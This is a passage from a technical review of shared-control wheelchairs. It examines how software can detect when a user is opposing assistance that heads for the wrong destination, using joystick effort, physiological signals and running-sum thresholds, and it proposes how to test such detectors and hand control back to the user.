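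The same study suggests why an idle joystick is hard to interpret. The user could be content, asleep, or frightened and have forgotten that pulling back stops the chair. One resident often fell asleep in automatic mode. Others were glad to let the chair drive when they were tired or when a corridor was crowded. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted it to drive when his symptoms made movement difficult but preferred to drive himself at other times. Mitchell (2014), a member of the team, had warned in a talk that autonomous navigation can confuse or agitate older adults with cognitive impairment.

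Researchers sometimes treat a lack of user input as acceptance of the assistance. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020), which did not involve wheelchairs, measured acceptance by the share of a run in which the user gave no input. That share averaged 33 per cent when users saw nothing of the robot's plans and 58 per cent when a display showed both its goal and its intended path. Showing the goal alone made no significant difference. The result is a good argument for displaying the path, because users who can see where a robot is going have a real chance to object. Without such a display, a lack of input may only mean that users haven't noticed the robot's mistake, as in the corridor before door B.

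Users may also give way to the assistance. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot that guides people towards an effective strategy, sometimes against their own preference, while trying to keep their trust. This may be reasonable when the user has chosen the task and the robot's strategy is better. But if a wheelchair is heading for the wrong destination, a user who adapted in this way would show little disagreement and end up in the wrong room. If people with lower cognitive scores do agree more with the chair, as Urdiales and colleagues wrote in 2008, some of that agreement could also be giving way, and the chair's mistakes would then be hardest to detect in the patients most likely to go along with them.

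### Users who steer differently because of the assistance

Software that infers a goal from the joystick usually assumes that people steer the same way whether or not it is helping them. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this assumption in two experiments, neither of which used wheelchairs.

In the first study, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into bubbles on a screen. They played once each with no assistance, an assistance weight of 0.5, and a weight of 1. At a weight of 1, their key presses could influence which bubble the program chose but did not move the ball directly. With half assistance, 11 players described aiming at clusters of bubbles, and several left the fine steering to the program. With full assistance, ten described pressing keys more or less at random and eight described giving very little input.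 Their key presses also differed measurably between conditions, which supports these accounts.

The players who made those random presses were mostly university students who had worked out that the program was largely ignoring their input. On a wheelchair, similar input might look like the random steering that the Rome group associated with poor cognition. Software should therefore check how much effect a person's input has been having before it attributes erratic input to the person.

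The second experiment comes closest here to testing a deliberately wrong goal. Thirty passers-by, nearly all students, steered a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The assistance pulled the arm towards three points around the cups and never towards a cup. At a weight of 0.5, participants succeeded in 42 of 120 attempts. Those who had struggled then tried again with the weight at 0.2 and the arm at half speed, and succeeded in 61 of 64. The five best performers faced a weight of 0.8 and a faster arm, and succeeded in 10 of 20. Because Aronson and Short changed the speed and the weight together and sorted people by skill, these figures don't isolate the effect of the weight. But they show that people can learn to work against a machine that has the wrong goal, at least when the task is simple and they have good use of their hands.

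Some participants found a position above the cup where their push balanced the arm's pull, then started the descent from there. The same kind of balance trapped the user in Jonnavittula and Losey's drawer example, but here it was useful because participants could choose where the arm came to rest.

Users who learn to compensate for the assistance push the stick past the direction they want to go. Suppose the autonomy command is straight ahead at full size, and the user wants an output halfway between forward and left. At an assistance weight of 0.2, the user has to push about 55 degrees to the left to get the 45 degrees they want. At 0.5 they have to push fully left, at 90 degrees, and above about 0.59 no push will produce the direction they want. Software that treats the stick direction as the intended direction will therefore overestimate the disagreement and may look for a destination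 too far to the left. If the assistance suddenly stops, a push that had been producing a gentle curve will turn the chair on the spot.

Disagreement can also decrease as users adapt to the assistance. P2 and P3 told Loke and colleagues that they were understanding the assistance better, and they had begun to change their driving to make use of it. In a follow-up, *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), Aronson and Short model the assistance itself as a dynamical system to analyse what a user experiences without assuming how the user will steer.

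New users may also push against the chair to see what it will do. One participant in the cup experiment first moved the arm around to learn how it responded. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, saw people deliberately steer a simulated vehicle towards the edge of safety to find out whether the assistance would save them, although the same people drove cautiously without it. Two of the care-home residents did much the same in a real chair. One tried to drive into obstacles and passing staff, and seemed more confident in the steering correction afterwards. The other said she was trying to run into something because she wanted "confidence in the chair". During a user's first sessions, a hard push towards a wall may be a test of the brakes, and the worst response would be to interpret it as a change of destination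 and release the brakes.

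## Rising effort and stress as evidence of conflict

A user whose chair is heading for the wrong room will probably push harder when the first push doesn't work, and may become tense or frightened. Sensors can detect some of this from the joystick, arm muscles, skin and pulse. But people also strain when they simply find driving hard, and several research groups have treated strain as a reason for the chair to help more.

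### Effort at the joystick

An ordinary joystick has a spring that returns it to the centre, so the angle of the stick roughly shows how hard the user is pushing. Once the stick reaches the end of its travel, pushing harder doesn't change the reading. Software can time how long the stick stays at its limit, but a user who is content with the assistance also holds it there to go at full speed.

Wheelchair dealers, technicians and clinicians told Gillham, Pepper and colleagues that some people with reduced hand function need a joystick that gives full speed at half its travel (*Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, 2018). Pushing this joystick past halfway doesn't raise the speed command, but software that reads the stick's raw position could use the remaining travel to detect a harder push, if the user can push that far.

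Strength also varies with direction. Buchhold and Baumgartner (2017), in *A New Input Device for Spastics Based on Strain Gauge*, describe a flat, force-sensing disc designed for people whose hands may cramp around a joystick. One patient's strongest push gave a reading of 510 forwards and 430 to the right. A reading of 300 was therefore 59 per cent of the patient's maximum forwards but 70 per cent to the right. The patient's backward pull was too weak to move a wheelchair unless the software amplified it. In the corridor, such a user would be weakest when pulling back to stop the chair from heading for door A.

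The disc's software learns each user's limits in about ten seconds and scales the readings to match. That calibration will become inaccurate as the user tires. The disc's shape lets a cramping hand slide off, so a spasm is less likely to register as a hard push. On an ordinary joystick, a spasm and a determined push can look the same.

A force-feedback joystick contains motors that can push against the user's hand. Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based shared control approach for a power wheelchair driving assistance system*, estimated the hand's torque, or turning force, from the stick's movement and the known torque of the motors. When the stick is still, their model reduces to

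hand torque = spring stiffness × stick angle − motor torque

If the motors push against the user, the motor torque is negative, and the user has to push harder to hold the stick at the same angle. The stick's position alone wouldn't show that extra effort. The estimate of the user's effort becomes unreliable at the end of the stick's travel, because the model doesn't include the force of the mechanical stop.

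In a driving simulator, Nguyen and colleagues tested a program that declared a conflict when the hand and motor torques opposed each other and differed by more than a threshold for 1.5 seconds. They added an obstacle that the program could detect but the participant could not see. When the participant pushed against the guidance, the program correctly registered a conflict and gave way, even though its warning about the obstacle was correct.

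### Corrections and divided attention

Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, tested 21 healthy people and one wheelchair user on an office circuit with three doorways. The chair inferred which doorway the driver was approaching and helped steer through it. Participants drove with one hand and used the other to press a button matching whichever quarter of a screen lit up. Slower reactions on this task suggest that driving is taking more of a person's attention. Frequent small steering corrections are another sign of effort.

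| | Healthy drivers, no assistance | Healthy drivers, assisted | Wheelchair user, no assistance | Wheelchair user, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time at doorways | 706 ms | 521 ms | 860 ms | 583 ms |
| Reaction time elsewhere | 531 ms | 470 ms | 1,032 ms | 541 ms |

Assistance also reduced the jerk in the joystick signal, a measure of how abruptly the hand's acceleration changes. Jerk fell by 23 per cent on average for the healthy drivers and by 34 per cent for the wheelchair user. Participants looked around less with assistance, and the healthy drivers said they had to concentrate harder without it.

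These results show what happens when assistance works, since all three doorways were on the chair's list of destinations. If a user's movements instead become more abrupt when the assistance starts, something may be wrong, though Carlson and Demiris didn't test a wrong destination. A chair couldn't run the reaction game during everyday driving, so it would have to rely on the joystick signal. Measuring jerk could also fail to detect the most determined opposition, because a user who holds the stick firmly against its stop makes no abrupt movements.

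Frequent corrections may also come from inexperience. In *Assessment of Joystick control during the performance of powered wheelchair driving tasks*, novices averaged 9.7 joystick movements when turning around on the spot, compared with 2.1 for experts. When moving the chair sideways in a tight space, they averaged 14.3, compared with 3.8. The chairs had no assistance, so conflict with it can't explain the novices' extra movements. Disability doesn't explain them either, because the novices had no impairments and the experts were daily wheelchair users.

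Getting such measurements from an ordinary chair normally means taking the joystick apart. In *SenseJoy, a pluggable solution for assessing user behavior*, Rabreau, Chevallier and colleagues (2019) avoided this by attaching motion sensors to the joystick. They processed the data afterwards, so their method suits assessment better than live detection.

### Muscles, skin and pulse

Measuring muscle activity requires electrodes on the arm. In *Myoelectric Modeling of Joystick Control for Adaptive Smart Wheelchairs*, Yang, Rice and colleagues recorded signals from five arm muscles in two non-disabled members of their laboratory. A model trained on one person's signals correctly identified which of four manoeuvres that person was making in at least 90 per cent of cases. A model trained on both people was less accurate and mistook six of ten left turns for driving forwards.

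Yang and colleagues propose giving the computer more control when the muscle pattern looks abnormal. They didn't record any abnormal driving, though, and a user straining against a chair that is going the wrong way might well produce an abnormal pattern.

Stress also makes people sweat, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. In *Detection of Stressful Situations Using GSR While Driving a BCI-controlled Wheelchair*, Cruz, Pires and colleagues measured this with electrodes on two fingers while 13 people, six of them with motor disabilities, steered a wheelchair using brain signals. When the participants told the chair to go forwards near a lift, an operator secretly made it go backwards. An expert judged that ten of the eleven participants with usable signals showed a skin response.

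An expert also found responses at about half of the narrow doorways and obstacles, though these were only about a third as large as those to the reversal. Responses in ordinary rooms and corridors were more than half as large as those to the reversal. A response typically begins one to three seconds after an event and peaks one to three seconds later. A chair moving at half a metre per second would travel one to three metres between the event and the peak.

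The sudden reversal at the lift is a rare test of a wheelchair moving against its user's command. A chair that smoothly drives past the right door may not cause the same alarm. Cruz and colleagues suggest that when stress is high, the chair's navigation system could "take full control, disregarding user's input commands". At the lift, this would have taken all control from users who were alarmed because the chair had moved against their commands.

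Increasing assistance makes more sense when it directly relieves the effort. *PulseRide* (2025) describes a wheelchair that uses heart rate and other heart signals to decide when to add automatic pushes. Across ten participants, the chair reduced muscle contraction by about 42 per cent on slate and 25 per cent on carpet. Propelling a wheelchair by hand is exercise, so a rising heart rate is a reasonable sign that the user needs a push. Moving a joystick takes much less exertion, so a fast pulse is more likely to come from fear, anger or something unrelated, such as a fever.

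### Two patients at a doorway

The strongest case for having the chair help more comes from two patients in the Rome trials. Fernández-Carmona, Fernández-Espejo and colleagues describe one of them, in-patient 17, in *Efficiency based collaborative control modulated by biometrics for wheelchair assisted navigation*. She was an 82-year-old woman with severe cognitive impairment who scored 3.1 on the MMSE and 47 on the Barthel index. When she had almost full control, she turned towards the door frame and kept trying to drive forwards. The safeguard layer held the chair back, and she travelled only 0.51 metres in 33 seconds.

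Her share of control was then cut to 50 per cent, but she drove at the frame again. The doctors asked for more help from the chair, and the researchers reduced her share to 25 per cent. This time she got through the door and travelled 5.91 metres in 35 seconds.

In-patient 10, an 84-year-old man, had similar physical abilities but a much higher MMSE score of 19.4. With almost full control, he travelled 0.85 metres in 64 seconds and failed to get through the door. He also failed with a 50 per cent share of control. With a 25 per cent share, he covered 6.06 metres in 40 seconds. Fernández-Carmona and colleagues blame his difficulties on stress from an unfamiliar chair and physical trouble driving it, but they report no measurement of his stress.

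The chair's software also multiplied each command by its efficiency score, so the user's share was not exactly 25 per cent. If the user's and the planner's commands were equally long, the woman's share would be about 16 per cent and the man's about 29 per cent, based on the patients' average scores.

Fernández-Carmona and colleagues write that patients with less control came to see that the chair was going the right way and agreed with it. The evidence for this is better for in-patient 10, whose score for pointing towards the next target rose from 17 to 51 per cent, than for in-patient 17, whose score rose only from 6.7 to 8.1 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the earlier figures come from less than a metre of driving, but they suggest that the chair got in-patient 17 through the door without much improvement in her steering.

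The staff knew that in-patient 17 was making a mistake because they had set the route. A chair that has to infer its user's destination lacks that information. If she had wanted to reach something beside the door, reducing her share would have taken her away from it. The chair moved only while she was using the joystick, so she could have stopped it by letting go, but pushing the joystick in objection would have kept it moving.

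### When a raised pulse reduces the user's control

Fernández-Carmona and colleagues next tried to automate this adjustment. Five healthy people wore a pulse sensor while steering a small mobile robot rather than a wheelchair. When their pulse was high, the software reduced their share of control from 50 to 25 per cent for three participants and from 75 to 50 per cent for the other two.

Participants' pulses usually didn't change, but changes were more likely near obstacles. One participant lost some control at the start and again at a doorway. Some participants had a naturally higher pulse, which left them with less control throughout the test. Participants were also more nervous because they knew their share of control depended on how well they drove, and the nervousness could itself raise their pulse and reduce their control.

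The researchers report that the robot drove better than they would have expected with fixed shares, but they give no results from fixed-share runs. They judged the driving by the same efficiency score, and the planner usually scored higher than people did, so giving it more control tends to raise that score. They acknowledge that pulse alone cannot show whether a patient is stressed.

Everyone in the test drove the robot along a set route, so the test couldn't show what would happen if the software had the wrong destination. In the corridor, a user with half the control can hold the chair still by pulling fully back. If the user's pulse rises and the software cuts the user's share of control to 25 per cent, the chair sets off towards door A at half speed, which would probably raise the user's pulse further.

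When a user is strained because driving is difficult, more assistance may solve the problem, but when the strain comes from the chair steering toward the wrong destination, more assistance makes it worse.

*Design of Co-Adaptive Interface System for Supporting Joint Task* (Horiguchi, 2005) tested a program that treated an operator's steering effort as a sign of disagreement. The program helped steer a simulated robot around a corner. When its sensor readings changed suddenly, it intervened and measured how strongly the operator steered against it. It then intervened less if the resistance was strong and more if it was weak. For the one operator whose results Horiguchi reports, steering was generally steadier than when the program added its commands to the operator's. The program only avoided obstacles, so the test did not cover resistance to being steered toward a wrong destination.

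### Telling difficulty from conflict

To help tell these cases apart, a chair could check whether effort rises with disagreement, whether effort eases when the chair briefly reduces its assistance, and whether the user consistently pushes toward somewhere the chair can go. None of these studies tested the checks for this purpose. The first two rows of the table are predictions, and the last two apply the checks to cases described above.

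| Case | Rises with disagreement? | Eases with less assistance? | Points somewhere reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair heading for the wrong room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User tiring on the way to the right room | Not at first | No | Yes, the chair's destination |
| In-patient 17 at the door frame | Probably | No | No |
| Simulator driver and the hidden obstacle | Yes | Not measured | No |

The first check can count the same input twice. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and the user pulls straight back against a full-speed forward command. If the user goes from a half pull to a full pull, the gap between the user command and the output rises from 0.9 to 1.2. Effort and disagreement both appear to rise because the user pulled harder. Comparing effort with the angle between the two commands avoids this double counting.

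The order of events may also help distinguish disagreement from tiredness. A user who notices the chair heading for the wrong destination will probably change direction before straining, while a user who is getting tired may become less steady before any clear disagreement appears. Gillham and colleagues list increasingly irregular movement as a possible sign of tiredness, but had no independent measure of their drivers' ability to check it against.

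The two Rome patients offer some support for the second check. Both remained stuck when they had almost full control, so the chair's steering was not stopping them. But those were separate attempts, and nobody has tested a brief reduction in assistance during a conflict. Based on Carlson and Demiris's results, a struggling driver's movements should become more abrupt when the assistance drops. A user who was fighting a wrong destination should steer more calmly, though perhaps still with a full push, because a full push gets them to the right room quickly.

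A force-feedback joystick complicates this check. When its motors stop resisting, the user needs less force to hold the same angle, so effort falls even if the user still objects. The program that Nguyen and colleagues built also resets its torque estimate to zero when it changes mode, which is when the check would need the estimate. Skin conductance is too slow for a brief check, because a response can take up to ten seconds to fade by half.

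Reducing the assistance suddenly could also be dangerous. If the user is pulling fully back, cutting *a* from 0.6 to 0.2 changes the command from 20% of full speed towards door A to 60% of full speed away from it. The reduction would have to be gradual, with the safeguard layer still on. Horiguchi's method of intervening more strongly and watching the reaction is less risky on a simulated robot than on an occupied chair.

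The third check would have helped with in-patient 17, since no chair can drive through a door frame. It is less reliable from a distance. From three metres away, the edge of the Rome doorway is only about 8.5 degrees from its centre, not much more than the 6 degrees of disagreement that Loke and colleagues measured without assistance. Users who have learnt to compensate for the assistance, as Aronson and Short found with a robot arm, may also push well past the place they want to reach.

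The check also depends on the chair's map. If door B is closed and missing from the map, a user pushing towards it will look to the software much like in-patient 17, pushing steadily at something solid.

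## Deciding that opposition has lasted long enough

A hand spasm can look like a determined push, but it soon ends, whereas a user whose chair has driven past the door they want keeps pushing. The software therefore needs a rule for how much opposition, over how long, counts as a conflict. If the rule is too slow, the chair travels further towards the wrong room, but if it is too quick, the chair stops helping someone who only twitched or steered round a bin.

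The examples below use the angle between the user command and the autonomy command, because that angle stays large when the chair yields without changing its destination.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is an instantaneous threshold, where the software declares a conflict as soon as the angle exceeds a set value, such as 40 degrees. This adds no delay, but any bump that throws the user's hand sideways triggers a false detection.

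A moving-average rule compares the mean angle over the last two seconds with the same 40-degree threshold. Agreement before and after a short jerk lowers the mean. But a user who steadily pushes 35 degrees away from the chair's course will not trigger the rule, however long the push lasts.

A minimum-duration rule requires the angle to stay above 40 degrees for one continuous second. The force-feedback joystick program that Nguyen and colleagues tested in a simulator applies the same kind of rule to torque, with a minimum of 1.5 seconds. The rule is easy to explain to a therapist, but a single reading below the threshold restarts the timer. It also takes as long to react to a full pull backwards as to a 45-degree push.

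A running sum adds up the disagreement that exceeds an allowance and never falls below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + (angle − allowance) × time step)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment, can track how long and how strongly the user opposes the chair. It adds up the amount by which the opposition exceeds an allowance and triggers an alarm when the sum reaches a set level. Suppose, for illustration, that the allowance is 20 degrees, which is above the chair's ordinary noise, and the alarm level is 60 degree-seconds. Opposition of 90 degrees exceeds the allowance by 70, so the alarm comes after 60/70 = 0.86 seconds. Opposition of 45 degrees exceeds it by 25 and takes 2.4 seconds. A 90-degree jerk lasting 0.3 seconds raises the sum to only 21 degree-seconds, and the sum falls back to zero about a second after the user and the chair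 agree again.

At half a metre per second, the chair travels 0.43 metres the wrong way before the first alarm and 1.2 metres before the second. Those distances start from the user's first opposing push, so they exclude any distance the chair travels before the user notices the mistake.

| Rule | Steady 90° | Steady 45° | 0.3 s jerk of 90° | 90° push that lapses for 0.1 s after every 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
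| Above 40° at any instant | At once | At once | False alarm | At once |
| Two-second average above 40° | 0.89 s | 1.78 s | No alarm | 0.99 s |
| Above 40° for 1 s without a break | 1 s | 1 s | No alarm | Never |
| Running sum | 0.86 s | 2.4 s | No alarm | 0.99 s |

The last column is the best argument against the minimum duration. Someone with a weak grip may repeatedly lose hold of the joystick for a tenth of a second while opposing the assistance as strongly as they can, and each slip would restart the timer.

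The running sum isn't always better than the average. If a user has a 0.3-second, 90-degree spasm once a second, each spasm adds 21 to the sum and the rest of the second removes only 14. The sum therefore rises by 7 each second and sets off the alarm during the seventh spasm, a little over six seconds in. The two-second average never rises above 27 degrees.

Tremor causes a similar problem, which keeping track of the angle's sign can solve. Suppose a trembling hand swings between 40 degrees left and 40 degrees right of the chair's course, spending a tenth of a second on each side. If the sign is ignored, the angle is always 40 degrees and the alarm comes after three seconds. With separate sums for left and right, each sum gains 2 degree-seconds while the hand is on its side and would lose 6 while the hand is on the other, so neither builds up.

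But separate sums fail when the user pulls straight back. A slightly unsteady pull alternates between about 175 degrees left and 175 degrees right, so the two sums keep resetting each other and the alarm never goes off, even though this is the strongest possible opposition. One solution is to count any angle above, say, 135 degrees towards both sums.

The designer also has to decide what happens to the sum when the stick is at rest. Suppose a user can push at 90 degrees for only half a second before resting for a second. If the software counts rest as agreement, the alarm comes during the third push, after 3.4 seconds. If it freezes the sum during rests, the alarm comes during the second push, after 1.9 seconds. Freezing is fairer to users who tire quickly, but the software should clear the sum after a long rest so that opposition from one trip doesn't carry over to the next.

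### A detour that sets off the alarm

A running sum can show that disagreement has lasted, but not why. In the earlier example of the cleaning trolley in front of door B, the user steers round the trolley, 45 degrees away from the planner's course, for three seconds. The sum reaches 75 and passes the alarm level 0.6 seconds before the detour ends, although the user and the chair want the same door.

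Less sensitive settings would prevent this false alarm but would make the chair slower to detect a real conflict. The distances in the table again assume a speed of half a metre per second.

| Allowance and alarm level | 90° opposition | 45° opposition | Three-second detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°, 60 degree-seconds | 0.86 s, 0.43 m | 2.4 s, 1.2 m | Reaches 75, alarm |
| 20°, 80 degree-seconds | 1.14 s, 0.57 m | 3.2 s, 1.6 m | Reaches 75, no alarm |
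| 30°, 60 degree-seconds | 1.00 s, 0.50 m | 4.0 s, 2.0 m | Reaches 45, no alarm |
| 50°, 60 degree-seconds | 1.50 s, 0.75 m | Never | Stays at 0, no alarm |

In this example, raising the alarm level to 80 does less harm than raising the allowance to 30 degrees. But a four-second detour would still trigger the alarm, because the sum would reach 100.

A more selective remedy is to exclude moments when the safeguard layer caused the difference. If somebody steps out of a doorway and the chair brakes, the user may push to one side to get past. The software can hold the sum constant until the braking ends. LUCI, the commercial sensor kit, makes this fairly easy because it recalculates its speed limits for eight zones around the chair ten times a second, so software can check whether a limit is currently reducing the user's command. Sensor noise makes those limits fluctuate, so REACT, the steering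 program that Loke and colleagues added, averages the ten most recent values before it acts. A detector that relied on the limits would probably need the same smoothing.

The exclusion can miss opposition at doorways. The frame is close on both sides, so the safeguard layer may be active the whole time the user is trying to turn in at door B. Freezing the sum, rather than resetting it to zero, at least preserves the opposition from before the doorway. Excluding only sideways pushes that begin after the braking starts may be better still, since someone who was already pushing left when the chair slowed down probably had another reason. The trolley detour also still counts as opposition if the user steers round early enough that the chair never has to brake.

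The allowance can also be based on how far the user's pushes normally stray from the chair's course on the way to the right place. If the average is 12 degrees and the standard deviation is 9, an allowance two standard deviations above the average would be 30 degrees. One measurement of this baseline isn't enough. Loke and colleagues found that two of their drivers used the joystick noticeably differently from one visit to the next, even on the same tasks with the same assistance. Driving also varied a great deal between tasks, most of all in reverse and in tight spaces. A baseline measured in a wide corridor may therefore cause false alarms at a narrow door on another day.

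Personal baselines can hide real conflicts too. The software should learn only from trips that ended where the user wanted to go, or it will treat opposition to a wrong destination as normal. Someone who habitually steers against corrections, like the two Rome patients with about twice the average disagreement, would also get a very large allowance. With an allowance of 50 degrees, as the table shows, a chair heading for a room 45 degrees from the right one would never set off the alarm.

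The last remedy is to clear the alarm at a lower level than the one that starts it. If both levels are 60, a user who relaxes for a fifth of a second lets the sum fall to 56, which clears the alarm, and about 0.06 seconds of renewed pushing at 90 degrees brings it back. The assistance could then switch off and on several times a second. If the alarm clears only at 20, the user's steering direction has to match the chair's completely for two seconds before the alarm ends.

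This works only if the software caps the sum, for example at the alarm level. Without a cap, five seconds of opposition at 90 degrees would raise the sum to 350, and it would then take 16.5 seconds of full agreement to fall to 20.

### The threshold in Robot Trajectron V2

In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) criticise a "disagreement threshold" that returns control to the user when the user's command differs too much from the software's. They attribute the method to two earlier works, an older framework for wheelchair driving and their group's first *Robot Trajectron*. They argue that a command exceeding the threshold may still be noise and that nobody has a theoretical basis for choosing the threshold's value, but they did not test it.

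The first version doesn't have a sharp threshold either. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Trajectron*, reduce the assistance on a robot arm according to the angle between the user's command and the pull towards the predicted object:

reduced weight = √(original weight × cosine of the angle)

The assistance's weight falls slowly at first because of the square root, reaches zero at 90 degrees and stays there for larger angles. At 45 degrees it is still 84 per cent of its value in full agreement, and at 80 degrees it is 42 per cent. On a wheelchair, this rule would help a user who pulls straight back much more than one steering towards a door 45 degrees to the side. The rule also does not depend on how long the disagreement lasts, so a sideways spasm would cut the assistance immediately, and the assistance would return when the spasm ended.

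To test how well their program predicted a change of goal, Song and colleagues recorded ten movements of a person reaching for one object and then switching to another. They replayed the recordings to the program and to an established method that judges the goal from the arm's position. Their program, which also uses velocity and acceleration, recognised the new goal better. But when they added random errors of up to 2 centimetres to the part before the switch, it did worse than the older method because it treated the noise as a change of goal. Any detector has to trade speed against false alarms. The replay didn't test the weight formula, since nobody was steering.

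Version 2 replaces the angle rule with a calculation that weighs the user's command against a prediction of what the user will do next. For each manoeuvre it considers, the software moves its predicted velocity part of the way towards the command:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (user command − prediction)

In one dimension, *K* is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the input device's noise. A smaller prediction variance therefore gives the user's command less weight. Suppose the software predicts no sideways motion, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, and the device's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. Then *K* is 0.1, and if the user commands 1 metre per second to the left, the estimate is 0.1 metres per second to the left.

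This step uses only the current command directly. Earlier commands affect it through the robot's past motion, which barely reflects them if the software overrode them. A user could therefore push left for several seconds without the evidence building up as it would in a running sum. This is an inference from the equations, but the results fit it.

One of those results comes close to showing what happens when the assistance has the wrong goal. A monkey with a brain implant steered a simulated robot towards a target that jumped to a new place when the robot was about halfway there. Over 1,786 trials, the monkey succeeded in 67.4 per cent with the assistance and 79.7 per cent without it. When the monkey changed course late, the software often overrode the change because its confidence in the old target was already high. In an earlier experiment, with a fixed target and an obstacle in the way,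 two monkeys succeeded in 71.5 per cent of trials with the assistance and 42 per cent without it.

Song and colleagues also tested version 2 with 26 people, who steered the simulated robot with a keyboard. They succeeded in 97.3 per cent of trials and never collided. In the other 2.7 per cent, they ran out of their 100 permitted inputs. In the examples shown of these failures, the robot was trapped near a destination the user didn't want, or prevented the user from going round an obstacle another way. These few trials barely lower the average, but they are the kind a conflict detector is meant to catch. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) extends the approach to moving and turning a robot's gripper.

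### Other detectors

Detectors on other machines show how much one could help on a wheelchair. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), a robot works alongside a partner whose behaviour suddenly changes. Detecting the change cut the collisions that followed it from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode. All the detectors brought collisions down to between about 1 and 1.3 per episode, so having a detector mattered much more than which one was used.

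Khoramshahi and Billard (2020), in *A dynamical system approach for detection and reaction to human guidance*, describe a robot that normally resists disturbances and carries on with its task. When its software detects that a person is deliberately guiding it by pushing, the robot stops leading and follows the person. A wheelchair must also distinguish disturbances from instructions, but it has to do so from joystick input.

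False alarms are a problem on other machines too. *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) describes a method that detects sudden jumps while a person steers a remote robot, on the hypothesis that a jump means a new goal. The method detected an average of 16.59 jumps in tasks with two goals and 10.46 in tasks with one. Operators with one goal had nothing to switch to, so treating every jump as a change of goal would have caused about ten false alarms on average.

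### How to test a detector on a wheelchair

A proper test needs trips on which the experimenter deliberately gives the chair the wrong destination. Each should be matched with a trip that has the same driver, starting point, route and speed but the right destination. If the chair raises an alarm on the first trip but not the second, the wrong destination is probably the cause.

Some of the trips in which the chair has the right destination should include a trolley to steer round or a person stepping out of a doorway. Without such obstacles, the driver has little reason to steer away from the chair's course, so the detector will raise fewer false alarms than it would in daily use.

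The experimenter should also vary how long the two destinations share a route, because the software's confidence increases along the way. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) ran a similar test with a simulated robot arm. Simulated users headed for the wrong cup for a set number of steps and then tried to reach the right one. With one version of the assistance, users who had headed for the wrong cup for longer were less able to get away from it. A corridor test with only an early fork would not reveal this effect.

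Drivers who expect the chair to go wrong will notice a mistake sooner than they would at home. Song and colleagues mixed in trials where the target did not move, so that the monkey would not learn to expect a jump. In trials with people, the experimenter should explain beforehand that some trips will go to the wrong place, without saying which, and keep those trips rare. The safeguard layer has to stay on throughout, and someone should be ready with an emergency stop, as the experimenters were in the study by Loke and colleagues.

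Four measurements matter:

- Detection delay is the time from the driver's first opposing push to the alarm.
- Wrong-way distance starts earlier, where the chair's route first departs from the one the driver wants. If the driver takes a second to notice and the alarm takes another 0.86 seconds, a chair moving at half a metre per second has gone 0.93 metres.
- False alarms per hour should count only driving with the detector running and the right destination set.
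- Missed conflicts are wrong-destination trips that end without an alarm, including those on which the driver gives in.

The experimenter also needs video and sound recordings to identify conflicts in which the driver only shouts or waves, as some of the care-home residents did, and to count them as missed.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about rare errors. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, a detector that raises no false alarms in three hours of driving could still have a true rate as high as one an hour, and a detector that catches all 20 wrong-destination trips could still be missing about one in seven. Loke and colleagues held driving visits of two to three hours each, but divided the time between three kinds of assistance. Three such visits might give two or three hours of useful driving per person.

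Even so, their schedule of a fitting visit, three driving visits and a final visit is a good model. They repeated some tasks on every driving visit to show changes over time. They varied the order of tasks and assistance between drivers, except on the first driving visit, when they increased assistance step by step so that people could get used to it. A detector test also needs several visits, because drivers learn how the chair behaves and their input changes from day to day.

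No published wheelchair study seems to have tested a detector in this way, though one could have gone unnoticed. Loke and colleagues studied wheelchair users over several sessions, but their study included no wrong destinations and no conflict detector. Nguyen and colleagues tested a detector, but only in a simulator and with a hidden obstacle.

Applying a running sum to the existing recordings from the REACT study would give a first estimate of false alarms per hour for real users. REACT does not steer towards a destination, so the recordings contain no genuine wrong-goal conflicts and every alarm would be false. The sum would have to use the angle between the joystick and the output, because REACT computes a command of its own only when a safety limit is cutting the user's speed sharply, and otherwise passes the joystick input through unchanged. The recordings are less useful for studying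 what happens after an alarm, because the drivers were reacting to what the chair did at the time and would have steered differently if it had given way.

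## Handing control back to the user

Once the software has detected a conflict, the simplest response is to stop assisting. This doesn't require working out where the user wants to go, or whether the conflict is about the door or the route to it. In the corridor, lowering the assistance weight *a* lets a user who wants door B steer there. Whether this is safe depends on which parts of the assistance the software removes and how quickly.

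### What to withdraw

In a wrong-goal conflict, the chair must stop pulling towards door A and stop making any path correction that steers the user back onto the route to A. The safeguard layer should usually stay on, because the user could hit a wall whichever room they want to reach. Farhadi and colleagues recommend a similar division for assistive devices in general, in which the human keeps final authority over what to do while the software continues to avoid obstacles.

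Results from Loke and colleagues show the danger of removing all assistance. P2, the sip-and-puff driver, had 16 safety incidents without assistance, 9 with LUCI, and 3 with LUCI and REACT together. P3, the driver with impaired vision, also had about five times as many incidents with no assistance as with both systems. The counts include emergency stops by the experimenters as well as collisions and drop-offs.

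The study also suggests that drivers differ in how much steering help they should keep. REACT steers around hazards without estimating a destination, so a chair could leave REACT on after dropping door A as the estimated destination. That would probably suit P2, but P3 had fewer incidents with LUCI alone.

Some safeguard layers steer as well as brake. Mandel (2026), in slides from the German research centre DFKI, describes a wheelchair that turns away from an obstacle inside its safety zone, or stops if it can't. Such a chair may still turn against the joystick when the user has just regained control. The conflict detector has to allow for this, or it will report a new conflict even though there is no goal assistance left to withdraw.

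### A switch, a fade or a stop

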